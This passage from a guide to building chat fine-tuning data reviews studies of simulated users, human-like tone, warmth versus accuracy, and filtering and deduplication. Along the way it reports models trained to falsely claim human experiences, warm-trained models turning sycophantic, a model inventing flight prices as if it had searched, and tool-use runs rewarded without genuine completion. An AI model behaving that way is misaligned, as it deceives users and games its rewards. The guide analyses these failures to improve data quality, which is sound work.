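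Successive versions of the SFT data raised Beam's win rate against GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, from about 24% to 37% before reinforcement learning, as estimated by an LLM judge that the team had calibrated against human ratings. One revision made the written reasoning in the chat demonstrations shorter and less formulaic. It had no immediate effect on the score, but the score then rose much faster during reinforcement learning, so a test right after SFT can miss a real improvement in the data.

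### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users are usually too easy to talk to. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and had simulated users attempt the same tasks:

| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Words per turn (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 21 |
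| UserLM, trained on real users' messages | 7.4 | 90 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to act as a human user | 7.0 | 418 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2, told to act as a human user | 5.0 | 659 | 131 |
| GPT-5.2, given a persona to suit the task | 7.0 | 2,102 | 300 |

The simulated users generally gave more praise than real people and revealed more about their supposed lives. Five of the seven simulators also made fewer grammatical errors. Detailed personas made some of these differences worse, because the models talked about the lives they had been given.

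Simulated customers also write differently from real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained polite phrases such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of real users'. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) classed 29.0% of human messages as short, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In *TRACER* (2026), over 90% of the Gemini and Doubao simulated customers that failed to pass as human lacked the typos, filler words and unfinished sentences of real customers.

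Telling a model to write more like a user isn't enough to make it behave like one. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to spread information over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typos. A detector of AI-written text still rated its messages only 3% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages. GPT-4o also slipped back into the assistant's role. When it asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant said it didn't know, GPT-4o tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time.

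Their alternative, UserLM, is trained to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. It starts from a base model and learns from WildChat conversations, given a summary of what the user wants and the conversation so far. It also learns when to end the conversation. In mathematics and coding conversations, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% with UserLM, so testing with the polite simulated user had overstated the assistant's performance.

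Liu and colleagues found that UserLM used a much less varied vocabulary than real users and left out personal details people normally give when asking for help with a job application. It also had an advantage in their comparison because it was trained on WildChat, the source of some of the test conversations.

### Whether realistic users produce better assistants

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users. They compared each copy with the original assistant, using LLM judges on WildBench, a benchmark of real conversations. For two of the copies, they also asked people who were using the assistants for a writing task:

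| Simulated user in training | Win rate, LLM judges | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Real opening message, then role-playing model | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-playing model with instructions such as "be impatient" | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on WildChat users | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The study with 283 people is a better guide than WildBench. WildBench draws on the same website as the fine-tuned user's training data, which may have inflated the score of the assistant trained with that user. People in the study still preferred that assistant, while the one trained with the basic role-playing user was no better than the original. Using a larger model for the role-play didn't produce a significantly better assistant.

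These assistants were trained with reinforcement learning, so the size of the gain may not carry over to SFT. The underlying problem probably still applies, because user messages are context for the replies even when they are masked in the loss. If every simulated user explains everything clearly, the demonstrations include no examples of handling a vague request, and the model faces a distribution shift in real use.

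A sensible procedure is to open each conversation with a real user message, as Reflection AI did, and try generating the later user messages with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Comparing the length and politeness of the simulated messages with those in real logs is an easy way to check how realistic they are.

### Restyling existing answers

When a collection's answers are correct but stiff, a builder can have a model restyle them, changing the tone but not the content. The instruction might be: "Rewrite this in plain, friendly language. Keep every fact, number, condition and warning. Add nothing new, and don't claim personal experience." Here is an invented example about leftover rice:

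| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Cooked rice should be refrigerated within one hour and consumed within 24 hours. It should be reheated until steaming hot throughout, and no more than once. |
| Good restyling | Get the rice into the fridge within an hour and eat it within a day. When you reheat it, make sure it's steaming hot all the way through, and only do it once. |
| Bad restyling | I always put mine in the fridge after an hour or so, and it's fine for a day or two. Just heat it up well! |

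The bad version sounds the most like a person. It also loosens both time limits, drops the rule about reheating once, and adds a made-up personal habit.

Catching such errors requires checking each claim in the new answer against the original, to find additions such as "a day or two", and each claim in the original against the new answer, to find omissions such as the missing rule. A program can compare numbers and names, an LLM judge can compare the other claims, and a person should read a sample.

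In multi-turn conversations, restyled answers must also be checked against later messages, which may depend on the old wording. For example, if the user's next message asks about "step 3" and the restyled answer no longer has numbered steps, the conversation stops making sense.

### Casual and formal answers to the same question

In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) used Llama 3 405B to write questions and Llama 3 70B to answer each one twice, separately and from scratch. They instructed the model to chat like a friend for one answer and to be formal for the other. They marked the casual answer as preferred in all 10,884 pairs and used DPO to train three models on these preferences.

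The casual instructions changed more than the tone. They told the model to share stories, called it human and told it not to mention being an AI. As a result, one preferred answer quotes advice from the model's supposed grandmother, while the rejected answer says that a language model has no personal experiences. Training on that pair rewards a false claim over a true one. In another pair, the preferred answer cheerfully admits to being a chatbot, which shows that an answer can be casual without pretending to come from a human.

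In 2,000 votes on which answer seemed more human, voters chose the newly trained Llama and Qwen models almost 90% of the time and the Mistral model 79.6% of the time. The votes didn't measure helpfulness. Some of the margin arose because the official models used phrases that identified them as AI, such as "I am just a language model". All three newly trained models were worse at following explicit instructions, with IFEval scores falling by 9.1, 3.0 and 9.3 points. Their average score on the other five tests changed by about a point at most.

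### Scoring human-like traits with HAL

*HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) derived its definition of human-like conversation from transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The researchers removed games with very short conversations, which left 557. GPT-5 guessed who was human in each game and listed its reasons. The researchers grouped the 2,735 reasons into 32 statements and later kept the 16 most informative.

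GPT-5 then rated how well each statement described each conversation, from 1 to 5. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one of two outcomes, learned a weight for each statement. The score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{16}w_i a_i+b$$

where a_i is the rating for statement i, w_i is its weight and b is a constant. A higher score means that the speaker is more likely to be human. The method classified 77.12% of conversations correctly. These are some of the weights:

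| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | +1.37 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | +0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | +0.47 |
| Building on the other person's message | +0.31 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Brevity affects the score most. Raising its rating from 2 to 4 adds 2.75, which multiplies the estimated odds that the speaker is human by about 16. The same increase for follow-up questions subtracts 0.85. Because the traits overlap, each weight shows only what a trait adds once the others are known, so the negative weight doesn't mean that people ask fewer good questions. But training a model to raise this score still rewards it for asking fewer of them.

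To create training data, Hasan and colleagues had eight models play patients visiting a doctor, using 1,800 invented personas. They scored the conversations and kept 7,175 pairs with a clear difference in score. They then used DPO to train seven models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. A builder could also use the same scores to select demonstrations for SFT.

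In the human test, 69 people played the doctor, chatted with two simulated patients at a time and chose the one that seemed more human. Across 326 comparisons among three models, the HAL version of Qwen2.5-14B had a win rate of 61.78%, compared with 53.62% for the original Qwen model and 34.29% for GPT-4o-mini. Each win rate combines results against both opponents. The totals imply that the two Qwen versions faced each other 108 times but don't show which won more often, so the evidence that HAL improved the model is weaker than its lead suggests.

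The participants' explanations fit the weights. Of the 55 who described their criteria, 22 mentioned brevity and 17 mentioned excessive politeness or formality. Seeming human is a reasonable goal for a simulated patient who helps doctors practice, but typos and a reluctance to explain would do little to help an assistant explain a tax form.

The two projects also differ in which traits they treat as human-like. Çalık and Akkus encouraged emojis, jokes and personal stories, while HAL gives negative weights to emojis, playful humor and concrete personal details. HAL's advantage is that someone building an assistant can see and change its weights. They could also apply HAL's method to conversations that users rated for helpfulness and, before scoring new data, remove any traits the assistant shouldn't learn.

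## How a human-like tone affects user preference and accuracy

In the tests of HAL and of Çalık and Akkus's models, people chose the reply that seemed more human, which isn't necessarily the one they would prefer to receive. Records of the answers people choose suggest that they slightly prefer a less human-like tone, though differences in content and length may explain this. Two research groups disagree about whether a warm tone makes a model less accurate, and neither has yet run the experiment that would settle it.

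### Measuring human-like tone with HumT

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, score a text by how much likelier it is to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

$$\text{HumT}(s)=\log\frac{P_{\text{he/she}}(s)}{P_{\text{it}}(s)}$$

Here, s is the first 300 characters of the text, and the probabilities come from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. If a text is 1.5 times as likely after a personal pronoun, it scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. "Hello!" scores above zero, and a piece of computer code scores below zero. As a check, four students labeled a sample of texts as human-like or not, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average.

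Pronouns, especially "I", and warm words are associated with high HumT scores. HumT therefore measures how personal a text sounds, but it doesn't measure whether a reply uses something the user mentioned earlier in the conversation.

Chatbot answers scored lower on human-likeness than people's answers to the same prompts but higher than ordinary web text. Base models learn mostly from web text, so Cheng and colleagues attribute the increase over web text to later training. If they are right, a dataset builder has a good deal of control over how human-like a model sounds.

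### Which answers people preferred

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples, including five datasets that record which of two answers was preferred. The preferred answers had a lower average score in all five. The gap was largest in PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers, often on contested subjects such as religion. Preferred answers there averaged about 0.04, and rejected ones about 0.08. HumT scores are logarithms, so these averages correspond to 1.04 and 1.08, which means the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like.

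Greetings were an exception. The preferred replies to them were 3% more human-like, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. People would presumably rather read "Hi! How can I help you?" than "State your query". In a second dataset, from the LMSYS chatbot website, preferred answers were less human-like even for life advice. Age, gender and race didn't explain people's preferences in PRISM.

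These figures are weak evidence that people dislike a human-like tone. Two of the five datasets don't record people choosing between chatbot answers. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, and Stanford Human Preferences compares Reddit comments. In the other three, the two answers usually differ in much more than tone. For example, when a user asked how to make some code asynchronous, one model replied "No problem, I can help you with that!" and another listed several ways to do it. The second answer has the lower HumT score, but people would prefer it for its content.

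Length is another problem. Texts with high HumT scores tend to have fewer words and shorter sentences, so a preference for longer, more detailed answers would look like a preference for a less human tone. Length may also distort the score directly. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested a warmth score that Cheng and colleagues built in the same way as HumT. The reply "OK." scored 0.153, while a 23-word message of sympathy scored only 0.091.

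### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues ran a fairer test by changing a model's tone and asking people to compare the results. They used DPO to train DumT, a version of Llama-3-8B, on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer also had the lower HumT score. They then selected 500 prompts on which DumT sounded clearly less human than the original model, and asked 492 Americans to choose between the two models' answers. DumT won on 40% of the prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

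The participants' comments help explain the near tie. Some liked the original for being friendly, while others found DumT less wordy and more to the point. One disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", reasoning that an AI has no feelings.

The comments also show that people can prefer a response for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. One person chose DumT's list of cheap flights from Rome to Vienna because it was less wordy. The list opened with "I've searched for the cheapest flights", but the model had no search tool, so it presumably invented the prices. The original model's list had the same fault.

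On RewardBench, which tests whether a model rates the better of two answers more highly, DumT scored 0.70 and the original scored 0.65. But a model trained on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone scored 0.68, so most of the gain came from preference training in general. RewardBench also unintentionally favors an impersonal style. In one of its mathematics sets, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones.

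Telling a model only to sound less human produced awkward answers that people found robotic. Dataset builders who want a plainer tone will probably do better by asking the teacher model to leave out specific things, such as praise for the question, offers of further help and claims to have feelings.

### Warm rewriting and factual errors

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether a warmer tone reduces accuracy. The revised version, published in *Nature* in April 2026, added another control and has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

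The researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, divided equally among six types, including factual questions, creative writing, advice and refusals. They used GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 assistant replies as if they came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". They instructed it to keep every fact, add little length, offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings. They then trained five existing assistants on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

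The warm models made more errors on all four tests, as graded by an LLM judge. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after statistical adjustment for the test and the language model. For example, when asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologized for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were right, and named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

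When users stated a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France, warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. In the same analysis, the gap was already 7.6 points when users stated no belief, so extra sycophancy accounts for only about 3.4 of the 11 points.

The scoring slightly exaggerates the medical result because Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of most tests. The original Llama-70B refused about 4.5% of the medical questions and the warm version only 0.4%, so the warm model was graded on some questions that the original had refused. These questions are too few to explain the overall pattern.

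Scores on two standard tests, GSM8K and MMLU, barely changed for most of the models. The main exception was Llama-8B, whose MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.2%. A builder who checked only those two tests could easily miss the harm done by warm rewriting.

### An average of 7 points and a range of 10 to 30

The abstracts of both versions report that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, which is hard to square with an average of 7.43. The detailed results suggest that the range describes the worse combinations of model and question. The researchers asked each question in 18 ways, with and without a false belief and with various remarks about the user's mood, relationship to the model or reason for asking. These are the increases in error rate, in points, for two of the 18:

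| Model | Question alone | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 14.7 |

Only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and wording reached 10 points, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. A single result, Qwen-32B's 27.5, is close to the upper end of the range.

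In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe warmer chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". That figure is the worst case, and average accuracy on questions asked without any additions fell from about 81% to 75%.

### The cold-tone control

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth was responsible. They had GPT-4o strip the warmth from the rewritten replies, leaving concise, direct and emotionally neutral ones, and trained the larger models on those. The percentages of correct answers for the two open-weight models were:

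| Model and question | Original model | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, question alone | 78.5 | 73.7 | 85.4 |
| Llama-70B, sad user with a false belief | 71.9 | 61.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen-32B, question alone | 82.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-32B, sad user with a false belief | 76.8 | 49.3 | 76.6 |

Training on these conversations therefore didn't have to reduce accuracy. The control also addresses the concern that GPT-4o introduced mistakes while making the replies warmer. A comparison of only 50 rewritten messages with the originals could have missed some. But the cold replies were made from the warm ones and would have inherited most of those mistakes, and the cold models still did about as well as the original models or better.

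The *Nature* version adds a cold GPT-4o, which also stayed close to the original. This is weaker evidence than the other two results because training GPT-4o on cold replies was unstable, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to use a lower learning rate than for the warm version. A lower learning rate changes a model less, so it is less likely to damage it.

They also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The cold ones are more direct, and practice at giving direct answers might by itself raise scores on factual tests. Llama-70B's gain of 7 points suggests such an effect. If so, the difference between warm and cold overstates how much warmth reduces accuracy.

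### Training on the original tone

Shi and colleagues argue that distribution shift, rather than tone, causes the loss of accuracy. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while the tests consist of single factual questions, so training on ShareGPT might reduce accuracy whatever the tone. They prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations in three versions: one with the original replies, one with warm replies, and an adaptive one whose tone depends on the subject. They trained three 8-billion-parameter assistants on each version.

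Both studies used TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Averaging Shi and colleagues' scores on these three tests gives the following percentages:

| Model | Before training | Original tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 63.3 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 55.3 |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, close to the loss that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. Training on the warm version gave slightly worse results than the original for two models and better results for the third. Warmth therefore added little or nothing to the loss for small models trained on this data.

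The paper gives more prominence to a larger drop in Llama's GSM8K score, from 0.39 to 0.25, after training on the original tone. That result is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect how the model handles the answer format. Shi and colleagues told the model to answer concisely, and one sample prompt specifies a bare number in a fixed format. The same model scored 77% before training when Ibrahim and colleagues let it work through each problem step by step. Exposure to ShareGPT's questions can't fully explain the drop, since warm training on the same conversations left the score at 0.41.

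The original-tone version isn't a perfect control either. ShareGPT's replies came from early ChatGPT, and the language model that rewrote them for the warm and adaptive versions may also have corrected or tidied them. If so, the original-tone models learned from worse answers, and the comparison understates how much warmth reduces accuracy. A better control would have the same language model rewrite every reply in a neutral tone.

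### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples from sources that resemble their tests. GPT-4o answered each prompt twice, once warmly and once in a tone chosen for that source:

| Tone | Share | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39.6% | Mathematics, logic and law |
| Professional | 29.1% | Medicine and safety |
| Warm | 16.7% | Mental health |
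| Firm | 14.6% | Users who are mistaken or seeking agreement |

Both versions lowered benchmark scores much less than the ShareGPT data did. On GSM8K, no model lost more than 4 points. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between training data and tests, which is plausible because several of the sources are the training portions of the same benchmarks. But the dataset was also less than a third as large. With one pass through the data in batches of 32, the models were updated about 150 times, compared with almost 500 for ShareGPT, and fewer updates usually mean less forgetting. Training on a ShareGPT sample of the same size would have separated the two explanations.

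Uniform warmth still had a cost on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise indicates is true. One prompt demands a persuasive article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. The percentages of honest results were:

| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
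| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 68 | 55 | 62 |

All three models were less honest on MASK after uniformly warm training than after training with matched tones. MASK has only 125 items, so DeepSeek's gap is about nine items and could be chance, but the other two gaps are less likely to be. The adaptive version also beat the warm one on MASK for every model in the ShareGPT experiment.

This result is some evidence against the claim that warmth isn't to blame, because the two versions share the same prompts and differ only in how GPT-4o answered them. But the smaller dataset has no neutral version, so we can't tell whether warmth lowered honesty or the firm and professional answers raised it. Firm answers also differ from warm ones in content, since they are more likely to contain a correction when the user is mistaken.

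The uniformly warm models did at least as well as the tone-matched ones on TruthfulQA and MedQA, and training Llama on the matched version reduced its score for writing code from 0.43 to 0.32. Matching can also leave too little warmth where people want it. On mental-health questions, Llama's empathy score from an LLM judge was 3.47 out of 5 before training, 3.36 after training on the matched version of ShareGPT, and 4.28 after training on the warm version.

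### Whether distribution shift explains the errors

Shi and colleagues' results don't explain the result of the cold-tone control, which their paper doesn't discuss. If ShareGPT's conversations reduced accuracy regardless of tone, the cold versions of Llama-70B and Qwen-32B should also have become less accurate, but they hardly did.

The two sets of results are compatible, though, because they cover different models. Ibrahim and colleagues made no cold version of Llama-8B, the smallest of their five models and the one whose general knowledge declined most. Shi and colleagues tested only 8-billion-parameter models and used about ten times as many conversations. Small models may well lose accuracy when trained on ShareGPT replies in any tone, while larger models lightly trained on them lose accuracy mainly when the replies are warm.

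System prompts provide separate evidence, because they change the tone without any training and so can't cause this kind of forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their original models, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, a prompt asking for warmth, and the losses were smaller and less consistent than after warm training. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4 points on questions alone and by 9 when users stated a false belief. Llama-70B's rose by 4 points on questions alone and was almost unchanged with a false belief. Shi and colleagues used the same prompt on two other models, and compared it with one that put accuracy first and warmth second:

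| Model and prompt | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 74.3 | 55.0 | 3.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm | 57.9 | 42.6 | 4.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy first | 79.9 | 58.6 | 3.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 82.0 | 75.6 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, warm | 80.9 | 73.2 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 85.3 | 76.6 | 3.79 |

Asking a model for warmth can therefore reduce its accuracy, sometimes by a lot, even with no distribution shift in training. The accuracy-first prompt made both models more accurate and slightly more empathetic than the plain prompt did. It included rules against agreeing with a wrong claim or softening a correction, which may explain the gain in accuracy. A dataset builder could give the same rules to a teacher model writing warm demonstrations, but Shi and colleagues didn't test whether a student model would learn to be both warm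 and accurate from them.

The studies measured sycophancy differently. Ibrahim and colleagues used factual questions with a known wrong answer. Shi and colleagues asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user had expressed a view, and counted agreement as sycophantic. Llama agreed with the user 96.3% of the time before any training, so warmth could hardly increase its sycophancy. Shi and colleagues' finding that warm training on the smaller dataset didn't increase sycophancy therefore doesn't refute the 11-point gap.

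In a more relevant test, Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to ordinary questions. This lowered Llama's TriviaQA score by 4 points before training and by 5 after warm training on the smaller dataset, so warmth hardly increased the effect. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues had found that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points. A dataset that resembles the test questions may protect against this, but Shi and colleagues didn't combine emotional messages with false beliefs, the condition in which Qwen-32B had lost the most points.

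### Writing warm answers that stay accurate

Both studies support not using a warm tone for every answer, and they show that a dataset meant to change only the tone can also change how often the model is right. They don't show that warmth and accuracy are incompatible. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would work.

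Such examples are easy to write. For instance, a user might say, "I've had an awful week and now I need a flu shot. I think the shot can give you flu, right?"

| Answer | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Warm and wrong | That sounds exhausting, and you're right to be careful. Plenty of people catch flu from the shot. |
| Accurate and cold | No. The flu shot cannot cause flu. |
| Warm and accurate | That sounds like a rough week. The shot can't give you flu, because it contains no live virus. You might have a sore arm and feel a bit run-down for a day or two. |

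The third answer acknowledges the user's week in one sentence and then plainly corrects the mistake. If warm language always accompanies agreement in a dataset, a model could learn to pair the two, so some of the warm demonstrations should correct the user.

Tone is best decided separately for each message. Shi and colleagues assigned it by source, an approach they call coarse because one message can mix a factual question with distress. For example, a frightened parent asking about a drug dose needs a precise number and perhaps a sentence of reassurance.

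Both studies started from models already trained as assistants, so results may differ for a builder who starts from a base model. Fine-tuning an assistant on old ChatGPT conversations can undo some of its developers' training. A base model has no such training to undo, but it could still learn from warm demonstrations to agree with users.

The comparison missing from both studies is therefore worth running. The same teacher would write neutral, warm and tone-matched answers to a few thousand prompts, keeping the facts the same, and the builder would train one copy of the model on each set. The test questions should include some from users who are upset or sure of something false. People should also compare the models' answers, since neither study measured whether users preferred the warmer models.

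## Filtering out weak and harmful examples

Comparing trained models shows what bad examples have done, but it is cheaper to remove those examples before training. The checks that cost least should come first, so that nobody pays a judge or a person to read a broken record. In an invented batch of ten examples, six steps in order remove seven:

| Step | Prompt | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
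| Format check | Write a toast for my sister's wedding. | Stops in the middle of a word | Incomplete |
| Duplicates | How long do I boil an egg?? | Same as another example's | Differs from it only by a question mark |
| Test questions | A word problem about train tickets | Correct, with working | Also in the builder's test set |
| Facts and instructions | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | "200°F" | It boils at 212°F |
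| Facts and instructions | Describe Rome in under 20 words. | A good description of 45 words | Too long |
| Scoring | Should I rent or buy a home? | "That depends on whether renting or buying suits you." | Restates the question |
| Human spot check | Write a complaint about my broken boiler. | A good letter | Contains a stranger's real phone number |

The order of the filtering steps also affects which examples remain. An LLM judge asked only for an overall score may rate a fluent but wrong answer highly, so facts need a separate check before scoring. The train-ticket problem would do well on any quality score, and only searching the test set for it would show that it should be removed.

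Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models, recommends separating training and test data early and keeping all examples from one source or template in the same set. Otherwise, a model-written paraphrase of a training prompt can end up in the test set and make the results look better than they are.

Some rejected examples are worth repairing. Shortening the description of Rome and deleting the phone number takes a minute and keeps two useful prompts.

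For the final human check, Raschka suggests reading random examples, which reveal repeated formatting faults, and difficult ones, which show whether the expected answers are correct. A builder should also read some of the rejected examples, because the remaining data won't show what an overly strict filter wrongly removed. Reflection AI had expert annotators review its automated checks on Beam's terminal tasks and revised the definitions of the checks in response.

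### Near-duplicates and test questions

Repeated prompts give one behavior too much weight. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing text, but near-copies need a measure of similarity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes splitting each sample into every run of seven consecutive characters, such as "How lon" and "ow long", and comparing the two sets of pieces:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

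This is the Jaccard similarity, the share of all distinct pieces that both texts contain. "How long do I boil an egg?" has 20 pieces. The version with two question marks has the same 20 and one more, so the similarity is 20/21, or 0.952.

Reflection AI removed a training sample if its similarity to another was at least 0.95. If one of the two came from a test, the threshold was 0.80. A lower threshold deletes more harmless examples, but a test question left in the training data can inflate a published score.

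The measure is unforgiving with short texts. "How long do I boil eggs?" scores only 0.52 against the original question. In general, changing one letter in the middle of a text alters seven pieces, so a text with n distinct pieces has a similarity to its edited copy of

$$\frac{n-7}{n+7}$$

The similarity score reaches 0.95 when n is 273, so a one-letter change can make the filter miss a duplicate in any text under about 280 characters. Many chat prompts are shorter than that, so a dataset builder could compare prompts separately from answers, with a lower threshold.

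Reflection AI warns that the method also misses paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents. For example, a 200-character test question copied into a 2,000-character training example gives a similarity of about 0.10. Dividing the number of shared pieces by the number of pieces in the test question alone would give 1 and catch the copy. Catching paraphrases requires comparing meaning, which builders commonly do with a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

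A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. Reflection AI used MinHash to shorten the search. A function turns each piece of a text into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with different functions gives each text a short signature.

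A second method, locality-sensitive hashing, divides the signature into groups and fully compares two texts only if at least one group matches. With an invented setting of 20 groups of five numbers, the chance of comparing two texts with similarity s is

$$1-(1-s^5)^{20}$$

A pair with a similarity of 0.8 has an over 99.9% chance of being compared, while a pair with a similarity of 0.3 has about a 5% chance. The search thus skips most unrelated pairs but occasionally misses a real duplicate.

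### Beam's filters for tool-use examples

A tool-use conversation can reach the right result and still be a bad example to learn from. Reflection AI therefore checked the whole record of each conversation, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It took the conversations from open datasets and from attempts at its reinforcement-learning tasks. It kept at most three attempts per task, and only those that earned full reward and fit in 64,000 tokens.

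Suppose a user asks the assistant to move a dental appointment to Thursday. Each of Beam's checks would catch a different failure:

| Check | Invented failure |
|---|---|
| Valid structure | Calls a tool that doesn't exist |
| Instructions followed | Moves the appointment to Tuesday |
| Facts supported by tool results | Tells the user that the dentist confirmed, when no tool returned a confirmation |
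| Reasoning consistent with actions | Decides to ask the user first, then moves the appointment anyway |
| Conduct | Looks up the same calendar four times, or pastes its raw output |
| Genuine completion | Moves nothing, but a faulty automatic check awards full reward |
| Same language as the user | Answers a Spanish message in English |

A program can check the structure, including whether every call has valid arguments and exactly one result. Most of the other checks need a judge. Some of the open datasets contained no reasoning, so Reflection AI added it and checked that it fitted the actions. The added reasoning plausibly explains what the assistant did, but it may differ from how the original model decided.

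The choice of judge made a large difference elsewhere in Beam's data. Models from one family had both written and judged the tasks that involved producing professional documents. When Reflection AI had a model from another family vote three times on five kinds of defect, only about 42% of the tasks that had passed the earlier checks remained. The new judge may have been too strict, but a second judge is still worth trying when one model family does both jobs.

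Reflection AI found that reinforcement learning after SFT amplifies habits that earn more reward than the alternatives, suppresses those that earn less, and leaves habits that don't affect the reward about as common as they were. Filtering the demonstrations is therefore most useful against faults that the reward doesn't penalize.

### What quality scores measure

Once the clear failures are gone, a builder may want to rank what remains. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) compares several common scores, which measure quite different things:

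| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | An LLM's rating of the example |
| DEITA | The instruction's complexity and the example's quality, as rated by two trained models |
| Instruction-following difficulty | How much easier the answer is to predict when the model has the instruction |
| DS² | LLM ratings corrected for likely errors, combined with a measure of rarity |
| Completion length | The length of the example |

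A good score should predict a better trained model. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested this in October with four simple measures:

- the total length of the example;
- the answer's length divided by the prompt's;
- how rare the answer's words are;
- how close the prompt and answer are in meaning.

For each measure, they sorted the examples, split them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each group. With two base models and two datasets, this took 48 training runs.

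The ratio of answer length to prompt length was the most consistent predictor. Training on the group with the highest ratios gave lower perplexity on unseen examples, meaning the model predicted their answers better. Closeness in meaning worked well on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the group with middling closeness did best. Almost half of FLAN's high-ratio examples were in that group, and when Necula and colleagues removed them, the group lost its advantage. Removing the examples closest in meaning hardly changed the results for the ratio.

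The two datasets explain much of this. They are older collections of academic tasks, and many of their answers are a single word:

| Examples | Median prompt, tokens | Median answer, tokens | Answer's share, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, highest ratios | 134.5 | 9 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions, the rest | 162.5 | 1 | 0.6% |
| FLAN, highest ratios | 44 | 24.5 | 36% |
| FLAN, the rest | 113.5 | 3 | 3% |

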